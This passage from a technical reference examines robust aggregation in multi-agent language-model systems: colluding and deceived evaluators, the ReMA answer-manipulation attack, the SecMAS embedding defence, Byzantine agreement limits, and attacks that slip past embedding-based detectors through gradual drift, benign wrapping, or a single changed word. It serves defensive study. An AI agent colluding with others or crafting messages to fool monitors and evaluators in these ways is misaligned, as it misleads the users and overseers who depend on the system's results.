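With a standard deviation of 20 points, 10% of evaluators colluding can close a gap of about 6 points, 30% can close about 23, and 40% can close about 39. This calculation ignores that scores can't go below 0 or above 100.

Disagreement among honest evaluators therefore helps colluders, as it does when agents estimate numbers. In Jo's test, the honest evaluators disagreed widely, giving one correct answer totals from 19 to 100 and one wrong answer totals from 17 to 94.

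### Corrupted evaluators and deceived evaluators

An attacker controls a corrupted evaluator and chooses the scores it reports. A deceived evaluator honestly reports its assessment, but a misleading answer has made that assessment wrong.

Research on robust scoring mostly deals with corrupted evaluators. For example, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that pays its members for good answers. Small scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 10, and the network combines their scores with a median, a trimmed mean or a weighted average. The simulated attackers add noise to scores, raise them, lower them, or occasionally do one or the other. They control only evaluators, and the threat model excludes tampering with the answers.

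Tian and colleagues also propose giving each evaluator a trust weight, which rises when its score is within 5 points of the group's result and falls otherwise. This helps against evaluators whose false scores are far from the group's result. But an evaluator that always scores its allies' answers 4 points above that result still gains trust. It gains trust more slowly than one that agrees closely, but the weights have an upper limit, so both can eventually reach the same weight.

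Trust weights can make deception worse. Suppose a convincing false answer gets a 9 from most evaluators and a 2 from the only one that detects the error. If the group's result is 9, the evaluator that was right gets a lower trust weight. It also earns less, because the network pays evaluators more for agreeing with the result.

### An attack that leaves the evaluators alone

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker controls only agents that write answers. Their response manipulation attack (ReMA), described at the beginning of this reference, refines malicious answers on a private copy of the system. They ran it on the same 500 tasks, again with two colluders in one group of ten.

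One of the aggregation rules they attacked was DecentLLMs, in which a manager uses several language models as evaluators. The attacker controlled none of the evaluators. The table shows how often the system's final solution was wrong, and how often it was the one the attacker had chosen. Each range covers the five subject areas.

| What the attacker knows beyond its own agents | Any wrong solution | Attacker's chosen solution |
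|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47–54% | 44–48% |
| The manager's model | 49–54% | 43–52% |
| The honest answers and the manager's model | 47–57% | 48–53% |
| The aggregation rule and the manager's model | 83–92% | 74–84% |
| All three | 90–94% | 80–85% |

Without an attack, the final solution was never wrong. In three simpler attacks, the attackers wrote misleading answers without first testing them on a copy, and the final solution was wrong on only 5% to 15% of tasks.

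Knowing the aggregation rule helps the attacker far more than knowing the honest answers. In federated learning, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that keeping the rule secret gave almost no protection. Here, secrecy reduces the attacker's success rate from over 90% to about 50%, which is still too high for most uses.

An attacker who doesn't know the rule may do so well because malicious answers optimised against one rule can also work against another. In another test by Wang and colleagues, answers optimised for a manager that summarises the group's answers also produced a wrong solution on 51% of tasks when the manager used DecentLLMs. Answers optimised for each of the other rules did about equally well, with rates from 49% to 56%. A text that persuades one language model to adopt a false claim seems likely to get a high score from others too.

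The attack also worked against rules without evaluators. When the attacker had full knowledge, a summarising manager returned the attacker's chosen solution on 87% to 91% of tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of CP-WBFT, a rule that selects the answer with the highest confidence score. In one version, the agents report their own confidence, so a colluder can claim to be certain. In the other, a trained model estimates it. Answers optimised for the trained-model version caused a wrong solution on 94% of tasks when used against the self-report version, and answers optimised for the self-report version did so on 83% of tasks when used against the trained-model version. Only SecMAS, Wang and colleagues' own defence, which compares the answers with one another, kept the attack's success rate close to zero.

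These figures depend heavily on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the tasks and their solutions, wrote and criticised the malicious answers, and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Claude Opus 5 checked the solutions to the tasks. Systematic errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's judging could affect the success rates, although it reported no wrong solutions when there was no attack.

When the goal was to cause any wrong solution, the attacker also had the correct solution to each subtask and used it to measure how far the group had strayed from it. A real attacker might not have the correct solutions. But an attacker aiming for a specific solution can measure its progress without them, and these attacks also succeeded often.

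The tasks may also have made the attack harder than usual. The group made no mistakes when it wasn't attacked, so the tasks must have been fairly easy for its honest agents. On harder questions, some honest answers would be wrong and the correct ones might receive lower scores, so a malicious answer could outscore them more easily.

### Why more evaluators may not help

A robust average protects against deception only if most evaluators see through it. Suppose a false answer deceives each of nine honest evaluators with probability 30%, independently of the others. It then deceives five or more of them about 10% of the time, so nine evaluators are much safer than one. But if the attacker improves the answer until it deceives each evaluator with probability 70%, it deceives a majority 90% of the time. Nine evaluators are then less safe than one, and adding more makes the attack more likely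 to succeed.

Corrupted and deceived evaluators also both count toward a false answer's majority. If two of the nine evaluators are colluders, the false answer has to deceive only three of the seven honest ones. If each honest evaluator has an independent 30% chance of being deceived, this happens 35% of the time, compared with 10% when all nine are honest. A designer who assumes that at most $f$ evaluators will give bad scores must therefore include both kinds in $f$, just as the designer of a vote must allow for both colluders and honest mistakes.

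Acharya and colleagues' analysis covers both kinds because it treats any judge whose score is far from the truth as contaminated, whatever the reason. If a fraction $\alpha$ of judges are contaminated, the bound on the geometric median's error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\alpha)$, much as the earlier bounds grow with the number of colluders.

The basic result of Acharya and colleagues assumes that judges fail independently. This is unlikely when an answer is misleading, because all the judges read the same text. Even without an attacker, Acharya and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the failures of different judges, and they extend their analysis to allow for such correlations. With a correlation of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, a judge fails 55% of the time when another judge has failed on the same answer. Their experiments with corrupted scores replaced the judges'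 scores directly, so they didn't test attempts to deceive the judges.

If all the evaluators mistake a wrong answer for a correct one, their scores may agree closely. The geometric median will then be very close to the average of the honest evaluators' scores, as the theory guarantees, but the group will still choose the wrong answer.

### One convincing answer is enough

Jo assumes that most workers are honest, but the selection step doesn't depend on this. The number of colluding workers that the system tolerates depends almost entirely on how hard its evaluators are to deceive. If the evaluators always recognised a correct answer, the system could select it even if only one worker in ten were honest. But if the attacker can write a false answer that the evaluators prefer to every correct one, one colluder among ten workers can get it selected.

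Additional colluders give the attacker more attempts. If each malicious answer independently has a 30% chance of outscoring all the honest ones, two colluders succeed 51% of the time and four succeed 76% of the time. Colluders can also support one another. In Jo's design, each evaluator reads all the answers together, so one colluder could argue that the correct answers contain an error while another presents the false solution.

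More honest workers help only by producing a better correct answer for the colluders to beat. They don't outvote the colluders, because the system chooses one answer without counting how many workers agree with it. When Wang and colleagues increased each group from 5 to 20 agents while keeping the colluding share at 20%, attacks on the various rules became only slightly less successful. Using a wider range of models also reduced the success rate.

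The evaluators' threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many colluding workers the system can withstand. Jo's attacker needed 47% of the evaluators and one worker to win with a crude answer. Wang and colleagues' attacker needed 20% of the workers in one group, and no evaluators, to succeed on most tasks when it knew the rule. The two tests used different tasks and models, but in a system with ten workers and fifteen evaluators, Jo's attacker would control eight of the 25 agents and Wang and colleagues' attacker only two.

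## Can written answers be compared as vectors?

A well-written false answer can mislead a language model that scores or summarises answers. SecMAS, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, avoids this risk by measuring how similar the answers are instead of judging their quality. It returns the answer that most resembles the rest.

### Krum for text

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries, so that similar texts point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a group of $m$ agents, of which the designer assumes that at most $f$ collude, SecMAS works as follows:

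1. Embed each answer.
2. For each answer, find the $m - f - 2$ other answers with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Add up these similarities. The sum is the answer's score.
4. Return the answer with the highest score.

With ten agents and $f = 2$, each score is the sum of six cosines.

This is Krum, the rule from federated learning, applied to embeddings of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2(1 - \cos)$, so the answer with the highest sum of cosines also has the lowest sum of squared distances.

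Taking the median or trimmed mean of each entry would work poorly for embeddings. Wang and colleagues point out that a single entry of an embedding generally has no meaning, unlike a cost or a duration. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If three answers have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each entry is 0, as in the earlier budget example, and the resulting vector has no direction. If we rotate the axes so that one points along (1, 1, 1) and another along (1, −1, 0), the cosine similarities between the answers stay the same, but the medians now give the point halfway between the first two answers. A rule for embeddings should not depend on a rotation that leaves every similarity unchanged. Even a sensible median vector would usually not match any agent's answer, whereas Krum always returns one of the answers.

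### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues assume that honest answers are close to the correct one. If $\mathbf{e}^*$ is the embedding of the correct answer, the probability that an honest answer's cosine with it is $1 - \epsilon$ or less must be below $\exp(-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2)$ for some constant $\sigma$. Their Theorem 1 then states that the embedding $\mathbf{e}$ of the selected answer satisfies

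$$\Pr\Big(\cos(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{e}^*) > 1 - C(m,f)^2\,\epsilon\Big) > 1 - m\exp\Big(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

$$C(m,f) = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which $\sqrt{1 - \cos}$ obeys because it is proportional to the distance between two vectors of length 1. If all honest answers have a cosine above $1 - \epsilon$ with the correct answer, each is within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of it by this measure.

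1. Any two honest answers are within $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of each other, so their cosine is above $1 - 4\epsilon$.
2. An honest answer leaves $f + 1$ answers out of its score, and at least one of these is honest. The answers it counts are at least as similar to it as that one, so its score is above $(m-f-2)(1-4\epsilon)$.
3. If a colluder's answer wins, its score must be at least as high. At most $f - 1$ of the answers it counts come from other colluders, so at least $m - 2f - 1$ are honest.
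4. The other colluders can contribute at most 1 each. The winning answer must therefore be close to at least one honest answer, with a cosine above $1 - 4\epsilon(m-f-2)/(m-2f-1)$.
5. That honest answer is close to the correct one. Adding the two distances gives $C(m,f)\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

For ten agents, the guarantee depends heavily on how close the honest answers are.

| Assumed colluders f | C² | Guaranteed cosine if honest cosines exceed 0.99 | If they exceed 0.96 | If they exceed 0.8 |
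|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 | none |
| 3 | 12.8 | 0.87 | 0.49 | none |
| 4 | 25 | 0.75 | 0 | none |

In the last column, the formula gives values below −1, which every pair of texts satisfies.

Wang and colleagues plot the cosines between honest answers and the correct ones and say they concentrate around "a relatively high value", which their results for final solutions suggest is around 0.8. Without an attack, the final solutions under SecMAS had an average cosine of 0.76 to 0.80 with the reference solutions in one set of runs and 0.80 to 0.84 in another. The judging model marked none of these solutions wrong, so two correct texts can evidently differ this much in wording and detail. If the answers to subtasks are similarly spread, the theorem guarantees nothing, even for two colluders.

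A typical cosine of 0.8 is worse than the last column suggests, because the proof requires every honest answer to be within the limit. If half the honest answers have a cosine below 0.8, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.17. Then $\epsilon$ has to be about 0.55 instead of 0.2 for the theorem to hold with 95% probability in a group of ten.

A second theorem limits how similar the selected answer can be to the one the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker's answer has a cosine of 0.3 with the correct one, and honest cosines exceed 0.96. With $f = 2$, the theorem still allows the selected answer to have a cosine of up to 0.96 with the attacker's. The proof also squares a difference without requiring it to be positive. When honest answers vary more, the difference becomes negative and the limit no longer follows.

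### Why the rule worked in tests

The case for SecMAS therefore rests on its experimental results, which are strong. With two colluders in ten, the final solution was wrong on at most 2% of tasks and matched the attacker's choice on at most 1%. This held in all five subject areas and at every level of attacker knowledge, even when the search had fitted the attack to SecMAS. Attacks also succeeded very rarely with three colluders in ten. When nobody attacked, the solutions were about as close to the reference as those chosen under the other rules.

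Malicious answers that the search had optimised against SecMAS were effective against the other rules, causing a wrong final solution on 51% to 66% of tasks when Wang and colleagues tested them. The answers could persuade a language model, but SecMAS doesn't use one at this step.

To help explain the results, suppose every pair of honest answers has cosine $s$, and all the colluders send the same text, which has cosine $t$ with each honest answer. With two colluders and $f = 2$, an honest answer scores $6s$. A colluder's answer scores $1 + 5t$, because the other colluder's identical text contributes 1, so the colluders win if $t > (6s-1)/5$. The table shows the value of $t$ that colluders need to exceed when $f$ equals their actual number. If honest answers have a cosine of 0.8 with the correct one and differ from it in unrelated ways, $s$ is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, but it is higher if they share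 some of their differences.

| Colluders in ten | Honest score | Colluders' score | t needed if s = 0.64 | t needed if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6s | 1 + 5t | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5s | 2 + 3t | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4s | 3 + t | −0.44 | 0.20 |

The attackers' chosen solutions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the solutions the system produced. By this calculation, two or three colluders who send such answers should lose, as they did in the tests. Four should win, because each colluder's answer has three exact copies among the four answers that count towards its score, so it hardly needs to resemble the honest answers.

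Wang and colleagues recommend setting $f$ to $m/2 - 1$, or 4 in a group of ten, when the number of colluders is unknown. They tested values from 1 to 4 against two colluders, and SecMAS was secure at 2, 3 and 4. That result doesn't show that a group with $f = 4$ can withstand four colluders. A higher $f$ shortens the list of answers that count, so copies make up more of it.

SecMAS became vulnerable with $f$ set to 1, below the actual number of colluders. The theory doesn't explain this failure. With $f = 1$, each answer is scored against seven others, and every honest answer still has seven other honest ones to be scored against. The same proof then gives a $C^2$ of 10.0, slightly better than with $f = 2$. SecMAS may have failed because honest answers are less evenly spread in practice than either the theorem or the calculation assumes.

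### One changed word

SecMAS selects a typical answer, which protects the group only if wrong answers look less typical than correct ones. They may not, because small changes in wording can reverse the meaning of a text.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a deployed safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine of 0.96, so the check raised no alarm. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. These edits had cosines from 0.83 to nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.87 to 0.99, so a different threshold would have helped little.

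Changed quantities and weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", were harder to detect than negation. Frias measured how often the embedding scored a faithful rewrite as closer to the original than an edit that changed the meaning. Guessing would give 50%, but for changed quantities the rate was 16% in one set of texts and 7% in another, so the text with the wrong number usually scored as closer.

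*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants. The versions differ by two unimportant words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one version raises the similarity to 0.98.

Part of the problem is that people replace most of the words when they restate a text faithfully, but may replace only one when they reverse its meaning. Frias found that when the two kinds of edit changed the wording equally, the best two of nine encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. *Sentence Smith* (2025) also finds many embedding models moderately robust to reversed meanings. Frias tested only ten pairs of texts for each condition, and a better encoder might do better. But a group of agents resembles the harder case, in which a paraphrase changes more words than a reversal, because honest agents each phrase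 the answer in their own words, while a colluder can take an ordinary answer and change one number.

Suppose two colluders obtain a typical correct answer from an agent of their own, change a figure in it and both send the result. If honest answers have a cosine of 0.64 with one another and the edited answer has a cosine of 0.62 with them, then by the calculation above each colluder scores $1 + 5 \times 0.62 = 4.1$ and an honest answer scores 3.84. The colluders win unless some honest answer is much more typical than the others. They don't need to see the honest answers, and setting $f$ correctly doesn't stop them.

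The experiments don't settle whether this attack would work. Wang and colleagues' search could have tried small edits, and it had access to the rule in some tests. Such edits may have failed because the changed detail didn't affect the final solution, or because the manager corrected it. But the set-up favoured large changes. When the goal was any wrong solution, the search rewarded results far from the truth, and when the goal was a particular wrong solution, that solution had to differ "substantially" from the correct one. Attackers often want a smaller change, such as a different dose, a later deadline or a missing exception in a contract.

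Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may fail if honest answers are not concentrated around the correct one. They also expect that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed, particularly when honest answers vary a lot in quality. Submitting an altered copy of a typical answer is a different kind of attack, because it exploits the embedding and could work even when all the honest answers are good.

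### Attacks that stay close to honest messages

Other defences use embeddings to detect attackers. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) studies two of them, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, which embed the messages agents exchange during a discussion and remove suspicious ones. Unlike SecMAS, both are trained detectors, but they also depend on malicious messages looking different from honest ones.

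Zhang and colleagues prove that such a detector must accept every message close enough to an honest one. Suppose the detector gives each embedding a score, accepts scores of zero or more, and gives every honest message a score of at least $\gamma$. If moving an embedding by one unit changes its score by at most $L$, the score stays at zero or above within a distance of $\gamma/L$ of any honest message. A harmful message whose embedding falls in that region will always evade the detector. Training on obvious attacks can make the region large, because a loose boundary is enough to reject them.

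They then designed three attacks for this region. Slow Drift starts with an honest-looking message and moves gradually towards the wrong answer. Benign Wrapper surrounds a short malicious instruction with ordinary reasoning. For example, a message may correctly explain that nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, then tell the other agents to choose carbon dioxide. Chaos Seeding encourages honest agents to disagree, so that their messages spread out and the attacker's message no longer stands out.

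On multiple-choice questions, agents running a small Llama model were right 65% of the time without an attack. The table shows their accuracy under an older, more obvious attack and under the three new ones.

| Defence | Obvious attack | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 37% | 40% | 40% |
| G-Safeguard | 42% | 43% | 30% | 44% |
| GUARDIAN | 34% | 33% | 30% | 35% |

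Without a defence, the new attacks do less damage than the obvious one because subtle messages persuade fewer agents. But both defences make the group less accurate under Benign Wrapper, presumably by removing honest messages instead of malicious ones. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.156 between honest messages and the attacker's, and 0.162 between honest messages that supported different answers, so a filter strict enough to remove the attacker's messages would also remove honest dissent.

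The defences did better with other models. With Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, for example, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under the three new attacks from 81% to 89%. Embeddings can therefore still help in some systems despite this weakness, but good results against an obvious attack are weak evidence that a defence will stop a careful one.

Zhang and colleagues also propose measuring how uncertain a model was about each word it generated, and blocking or discounting messages with low confidence. Under Benign Wrapper, accuracy rose to 49%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities for each word, and a colluder that runs its own model could presumably report false ones.

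### When honest answers differ more than attacks do

A filter based on similarity works only if malicious answers are further from the honest ones than the honest answers are from one another. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured both distances in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. In their system, each agent gives a verdict on a claim, cites evidence and explains its reasoning. The attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning.

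Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each answer's embedding and the geometric median of the honest embeddings. Half of the honest answers scored above 0.86, but a tenth scored below 0.55. The attackers' answers had median scores between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the kind of attack, so many were closer to the geometric median than some of the honest answers. Xu and colleagues compare this with Baruch and colleagues' attack on federated learning, in which the colluders' changes are smaller than the normal variation among honest clients.

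An encoder trained for the purpose caught at most 8% of these attacks when allowed to reject 5% of honest answers. A simpler test, which checked how similar an answer's wording was to the others', caught 38% to 80%. This test might do worse against an attacker who copies an honest answer and changes one word, because nearly all the wording would still be similar.

An honest specialist's answer may also be an outlier because the specialist saw evidence that the other agents did not, as Brito and Baquero (2026) note in *When Latent Agents Lie*. If ten agents each read a different chapter of a contract and only one finds the clause that allows early termination, SecMAS will tend to discard the answer the user needs. SecMAS suits groups in which all agents answer the same question from the same material, as in Wang and colleagues' tests.

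A stricter answer format reduces the problem. When Xu and colleagues restricted the form of the agents' output, the spread among honest answers fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, while the attackers' answers stayed as far away as before, so the attacks stood out. A manager could go further and ask for the decisive number or verdict in a separate field, where an answer with one changed digit counts as a different answer rather than a similar one.

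Once the answers contain such a field, the manager can count the verdicts directly, and comparing embeddings may do little more to protect the verdict itself. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their own protocol, whenever enough similar answers support a verdict to guarantee that it is valid, its lead in a simple count already exceeds $f$. In their tests, the rule that compared meanings and the rule that counted verdicts accepted results on the same tasks.

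## What changes when no trusted party combines the answers?

The rules so far have mostly relied on a manager that receives one answer from each agent and applies the rule honestly. Some groups have no such manager, perhaps because the agents belong to different parties that don't trust one another to count the answers. Each agent then has to collect the others' answers and apply the rule itself.

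Without a trusted party to combine the answers, colluders can make the honest agents disagree about the result by telling them different things, as in the earlier example of a vote between A and B. The honest agents have to agree on what everyone said before they can safely use a median or a vote.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, defined this task exactly. Each participant starts with a private value and can send messages to each of the others. At the end, all honest participants must hold the same list of values, one for each participant. The entry for an honest participant must be the value it started with, while the entry for a Byzantine participant can be anything.

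A group of $n$ agents can provably tolerate $f$ Byzantine participants only if $n \ge 3f + 1$. The smallest impossible case has three agents, A, B and C, one of which is Byzantine. Suppose C votes to approve or reject a project, and A and B then tell each other what C said. The table shows what A and B hear, depending on who is lying.

| Liar | A hears from C | A hears from B about C | B hears from C | B hears from A about C | Requirement |
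|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | approve | reject | approve | approve | A records "approve" |
| A | reject | reject | reject | approve | B records "reject" |
| C | approve | reject | reject | approve | A and B record the same vote |

A hears the same two messages whether B or C is lying. If B is lying, C is honest, and A must record "approve". Because A can't tell the two cases apart, it also records "approve" when C is lying. B likewise can't tell whether A or C is lying, and records "reject" in both cases. So when C is lying, A and B end up with different lists.

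As Roughgarden (2021) explains in lecture notes, an honest agent may be able to tell that one of the other two is lying, but not which one, because either could be framing the other. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep imitating an honest agent that heard something different. The proof by Pease and colleagues covers any number of rounds.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease extend the result to larger groups in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Suppose some procedure let nine agents tolerate three colluders. Three agents could then each play three of the nine, and one liar among them would control only three parts. The procedure would therefore bring the three agents to agreement despite the liar, which is impossible.

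### How four agents manage it

In a group of four agents, A, B, C and D, the first three can agree on D's vote in two rounds. First, D sends its vote to each of them. Then each tells the other two what it received. Each now has three reports and records the majority.

If D is honest and C lies, A and B each have two true reports and one false one. If D lies by telling A and B "approve" but C "reject", the other three honestly pass on what they heard. All three then have the same reports, two for "approve" and one for "reject", so they record "approve".

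Tolerating $f$ colluders this way takes $f + 1$ rounds. After the first round, agents relay the messages they received in the previous one. With ten agents and three colluders, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues needs 3,609 messages to share a single agent's answer, and about 36,000 to share all ten. Ordinary software can easily handle this many messages, but it would be far too many for language models to read and write.

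Once the honest agents hold the same list of answers, each can apply the same fixed formula and get the same result, as if a trusted manager had done it. If they instead use a language model to summarise or score the answers, two agents may get different results from the same list, and they would then have to agree on the output as well.

A group of ten agents can tolerate three colluders without a manager, and four if a trusted manager takes the median of their answers. The limit drops from one half to one third because, without a manager, no honest agent sees what the colluders told the others.

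Agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can change a majority decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of two defensible battle plans, but not of a factual question with one right answer.

### Signatures and deadlines

The argument with three agents depends on B being able to forge a vote from C. Digital signatures prevent this, because B can't produce a "reject" that carries C's signature. If A and B find that C signed two different votes, they know that C is the liar, and both record "no answer".

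Pease and colleagues show that, with signatures, the honest participants can agree on a list however many of the others are Byzantine. But a median or vote taken from that list still needs an honest majority, so tolerating $f$ colluders takes at least $2f + 1$ members, as it does with a trusted manager. Signatures therefore raise the limit for ten agents from three colluders to four.

This holds only if the agents know how long a message can take, so that they can treat silence as a fault. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies two cases: a limit on delays exists but the participants don't know it, or the limit is known but takes effect only after some unknown time. In both cases the group needs at least $3f + 1$ agents, with or without signatures.

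In Roughgarden's derivation, an honest agent can't wait for more than $n - f$ answers, because the $f$ colluders may never reply. But the missing agents may be honest and slow, so all $f$ colluders may be among those that replied. Honest agents must outnumber colluders among the replies, which requires $f < (n-f)/2$, or $f < n/3$. With ten agents and three colluders, an agent hears from seven, of which at least four are honest. With four colluders, it hears from six, of which as few as two may be honest.

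*On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, shows why signatures don't help here. Suppose nine agents are split into left, middle and right groups of three, and the middle group colludes. The colluders sign "approve" in their messages to the left group and "reject" in their messages to the right group, while the network delays all messages between left and right. The left and right groups must each decide without waiting for the other, because the other may have crashed. By the time they can compare signatures, they have already decided differently.

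If message delays have no limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee exact agreement, even if the only possible failure is one participant stopping. The table shows how many colluders a group of ten can tolerate if the result must also depend on an honest majority.

| Message delays | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | 3 | 4 |
| Unknown limit, or one that holds only eventually | 3 | 3 |
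| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Language model agents fit the first row only if someone imposes a deadline, because one agent may answer in seconds while another takes an hour. Dwork and colleagues warn that if the deadline is too short, every participant may soon count as faulty. In a group of ten with signatures, three colluders and two slow honest agents would count as five faulty agents, one more than the limit of four.

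### Settling for almost the same number

Agents that estimate a number may not need to agree exactly. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) requires only that honest final values fall within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the honest participants' starting values.

In each round, every agent sends its current number to all the others. It then drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest numbers it received, keeps the lowest remaining number and every $f$-th one above it, and adopts their average. If $n \ge 3f + 1$, each round divides the gap between the furthest honest agents by at least

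$$\left\lfloor \frac{n - 2f - 1}{f} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For ten agents, this factor is 8 if $f$ is 1, 3 if $f$ is 2, and 2 if $f$ is 3.

The seven honest cost estimates used earlier run from 96 to 104. Suppose three colluders send one million to some agents and minus one million to others. After trimming, agents that receive the high lie are left with 100, 101, 102 and 104, and they move to 102, the average of the lowest and highest. Agents that receive the low lie are left with 96, 98, 99 and 100, and move to 98. The gap has shrunk from 8 to 4, and it will be at most 2 after a second round and at most 1 after a third.

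An ordinary trimmed mean can converge more slowly than the rule of Dolev and colleagues. If four honest agents hold 0 and three hold 1, colluders can leave one agent with the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 after trimming, and another with four zeros. The trimmed mean puts these two agents at 0.75 and 0, while the rule of Dolev and colleagues brings them closer, to 0.5 and 0.

Colluders can also waste time. Each agent uses the range of numbers it receives in the first round to decide how many rounds to run. If the agents want their final answers to be within 1 of each other, the honest estimates alone would require 3 rounds, but a false estimate of one million raises this to 20.

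Accepting approximate agreement doesn't raise the fault threshold when delays have a known limit. Lamport and colleagues showed that, without signatures, approximate agreement also requires more than two thirds of the participants to be honest. But it is still possible when delays have no limit, whereas exact agreement is not. The algorithm of Dolev and colleagues then needs $n \ge 5f + 1$, so ten agents can tolerate one colluder.

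### Vectors need far more agents

For vectors, the natural counterpart of "within the honest range" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest vectors. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, prove that agreeing on a point in the convex hull of the honest vectors requires

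$$n \ge \max\big(3f + 1,\; (d+1)f + 1\big)$$

when delays have a known limit and the vectors have $d$ entries. If delays have no limit, even approximate agreement requires $n \ge (d+2)f + 1$.

A budget example shows why the dimension matters. Suppose four agents divide a budget among four items, and each gives everything to a different item. Because the shares add up to 1, three numbers determine the fourth, so $d$ is 3. The four proposals are the corners of a triangular pyramid. Any one of them may come from a colluder, so a safe result must be a weighted average of the proposals in every set of three. That would place it on all four faces of the pyramid, but no point lies on all four. With five agents and at most one colluder, a safe point always exists.

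A trusted manager would face the same difficulty, because it would receive the same proposals. The dependence on $d$ comes from requiring the result to lie in the convex hull. The geometric median avoids this dependence by dropping that requirement.

A group of ten agents can tolerate three colluders if the agents' vectors have one or two entries, two colluders if the vectors have three entries, and one colluder if they have four to eight. With nine or more entries, the group can't tolerate any. For embeddings with 1,000 entries, a group needs 1,002 agents to withstand one colluder, and 1,001 more for each additional one.

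Even when a safe point exists, it can be a poor summary of the honest answers. Cambus and colleagues give an example with ten agents, each sending a vector with eight entries. Eight honest agents send almost the same vector, a ninth sends a very different one, and the only colluder copies the ninth. The ninth agent's vector is then the only point that is safe no matter which agent is lying. Choosing it satisfies the convex hull requirement, but the result is far from the answers of eight of the nine honest agents.

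### The geometric median without a server

Cambus and colleagues looked for a procedure that lets agents agree on a point near the geometric median of the honest vectors. Colluders can keep the obvious procedure from ever converging. In that procedure, each agent finds the $n - f$ received vectors that lie closest together, moves to their geometric median, and repeats.

Suppose eight honest agents divide evenly between two points, left and right, and one colluder joins each side. Each colluder sends its vector only to the honest agents on its own side, so an honest agent on the left receives five left vectors and four right ones. Every set of eight vectors it could choose includes both points, so all the sets are equally spread out, and the agent may choose one with five left vectors and three right ones. The geometric median of that set is the left point, so the agent stays there. Agents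 on the right stay put for the same reason, and the next round starts from the same position.

The procedure that Cambus and colleagues propose works with boxes. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. For each entry, it drops enough of the highest and lowest values to exclude extreme lies. The remaining ranges form a box.
2. It calculates the geometric median of every possible set of $n - f$ received vectors and draws the smallest box that contains them all.
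3. It moves to the centre of the region where the two boxes overlap.

If fewer than a third of the agents collude, each round at least halves the largest difference between honest agents' vectors in any entry. The procedure assumes that a colluder can send nothing to some agents but can't send different vectors to different agents.

For vectors with $d$ entries, the distance from the result to the true geometric median is at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the medians from step 2. This factor is about 4.5 for evaluators' scores with five entries, but about 63 for embeddings with 1,000 entries, which makes the guarantee weak for them. With one Byzantine client among ten, image classifiers trained this way reached over 78% accuracy in every setting, but the attacks were crashes and reversed gradients rather than small false values tailored to the rule.

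Robust rules that work well with a server can perform poorly without one. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) found this for Krum, the geometric median and the median of each entry. They tested ten honest and two Byzantine participants in a network where each pair had a 70% chance of being connected. Wu and colleagues also show that many robust rules can leave honest participants in permanent disagreement even when nobody is attacking, because each participant applies the rule to a different set of neighbours.

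### Where the colluders sit

When some agents can't communicate directly, the number of colluders alone isn't enough to tell whether a group is safe. Consider eight agents in two groups of four. Everyone within a group can communicate, and each agent also has one partner in the other group. Suppose one group believes A, the other believes B, and each agent discards the one message that differs most from its own view. Each agent receives three messages that agree with it and one from its partner that doesn't, so it discards its partner's message. The groups will disagree forever, even though all eight agents are honest.

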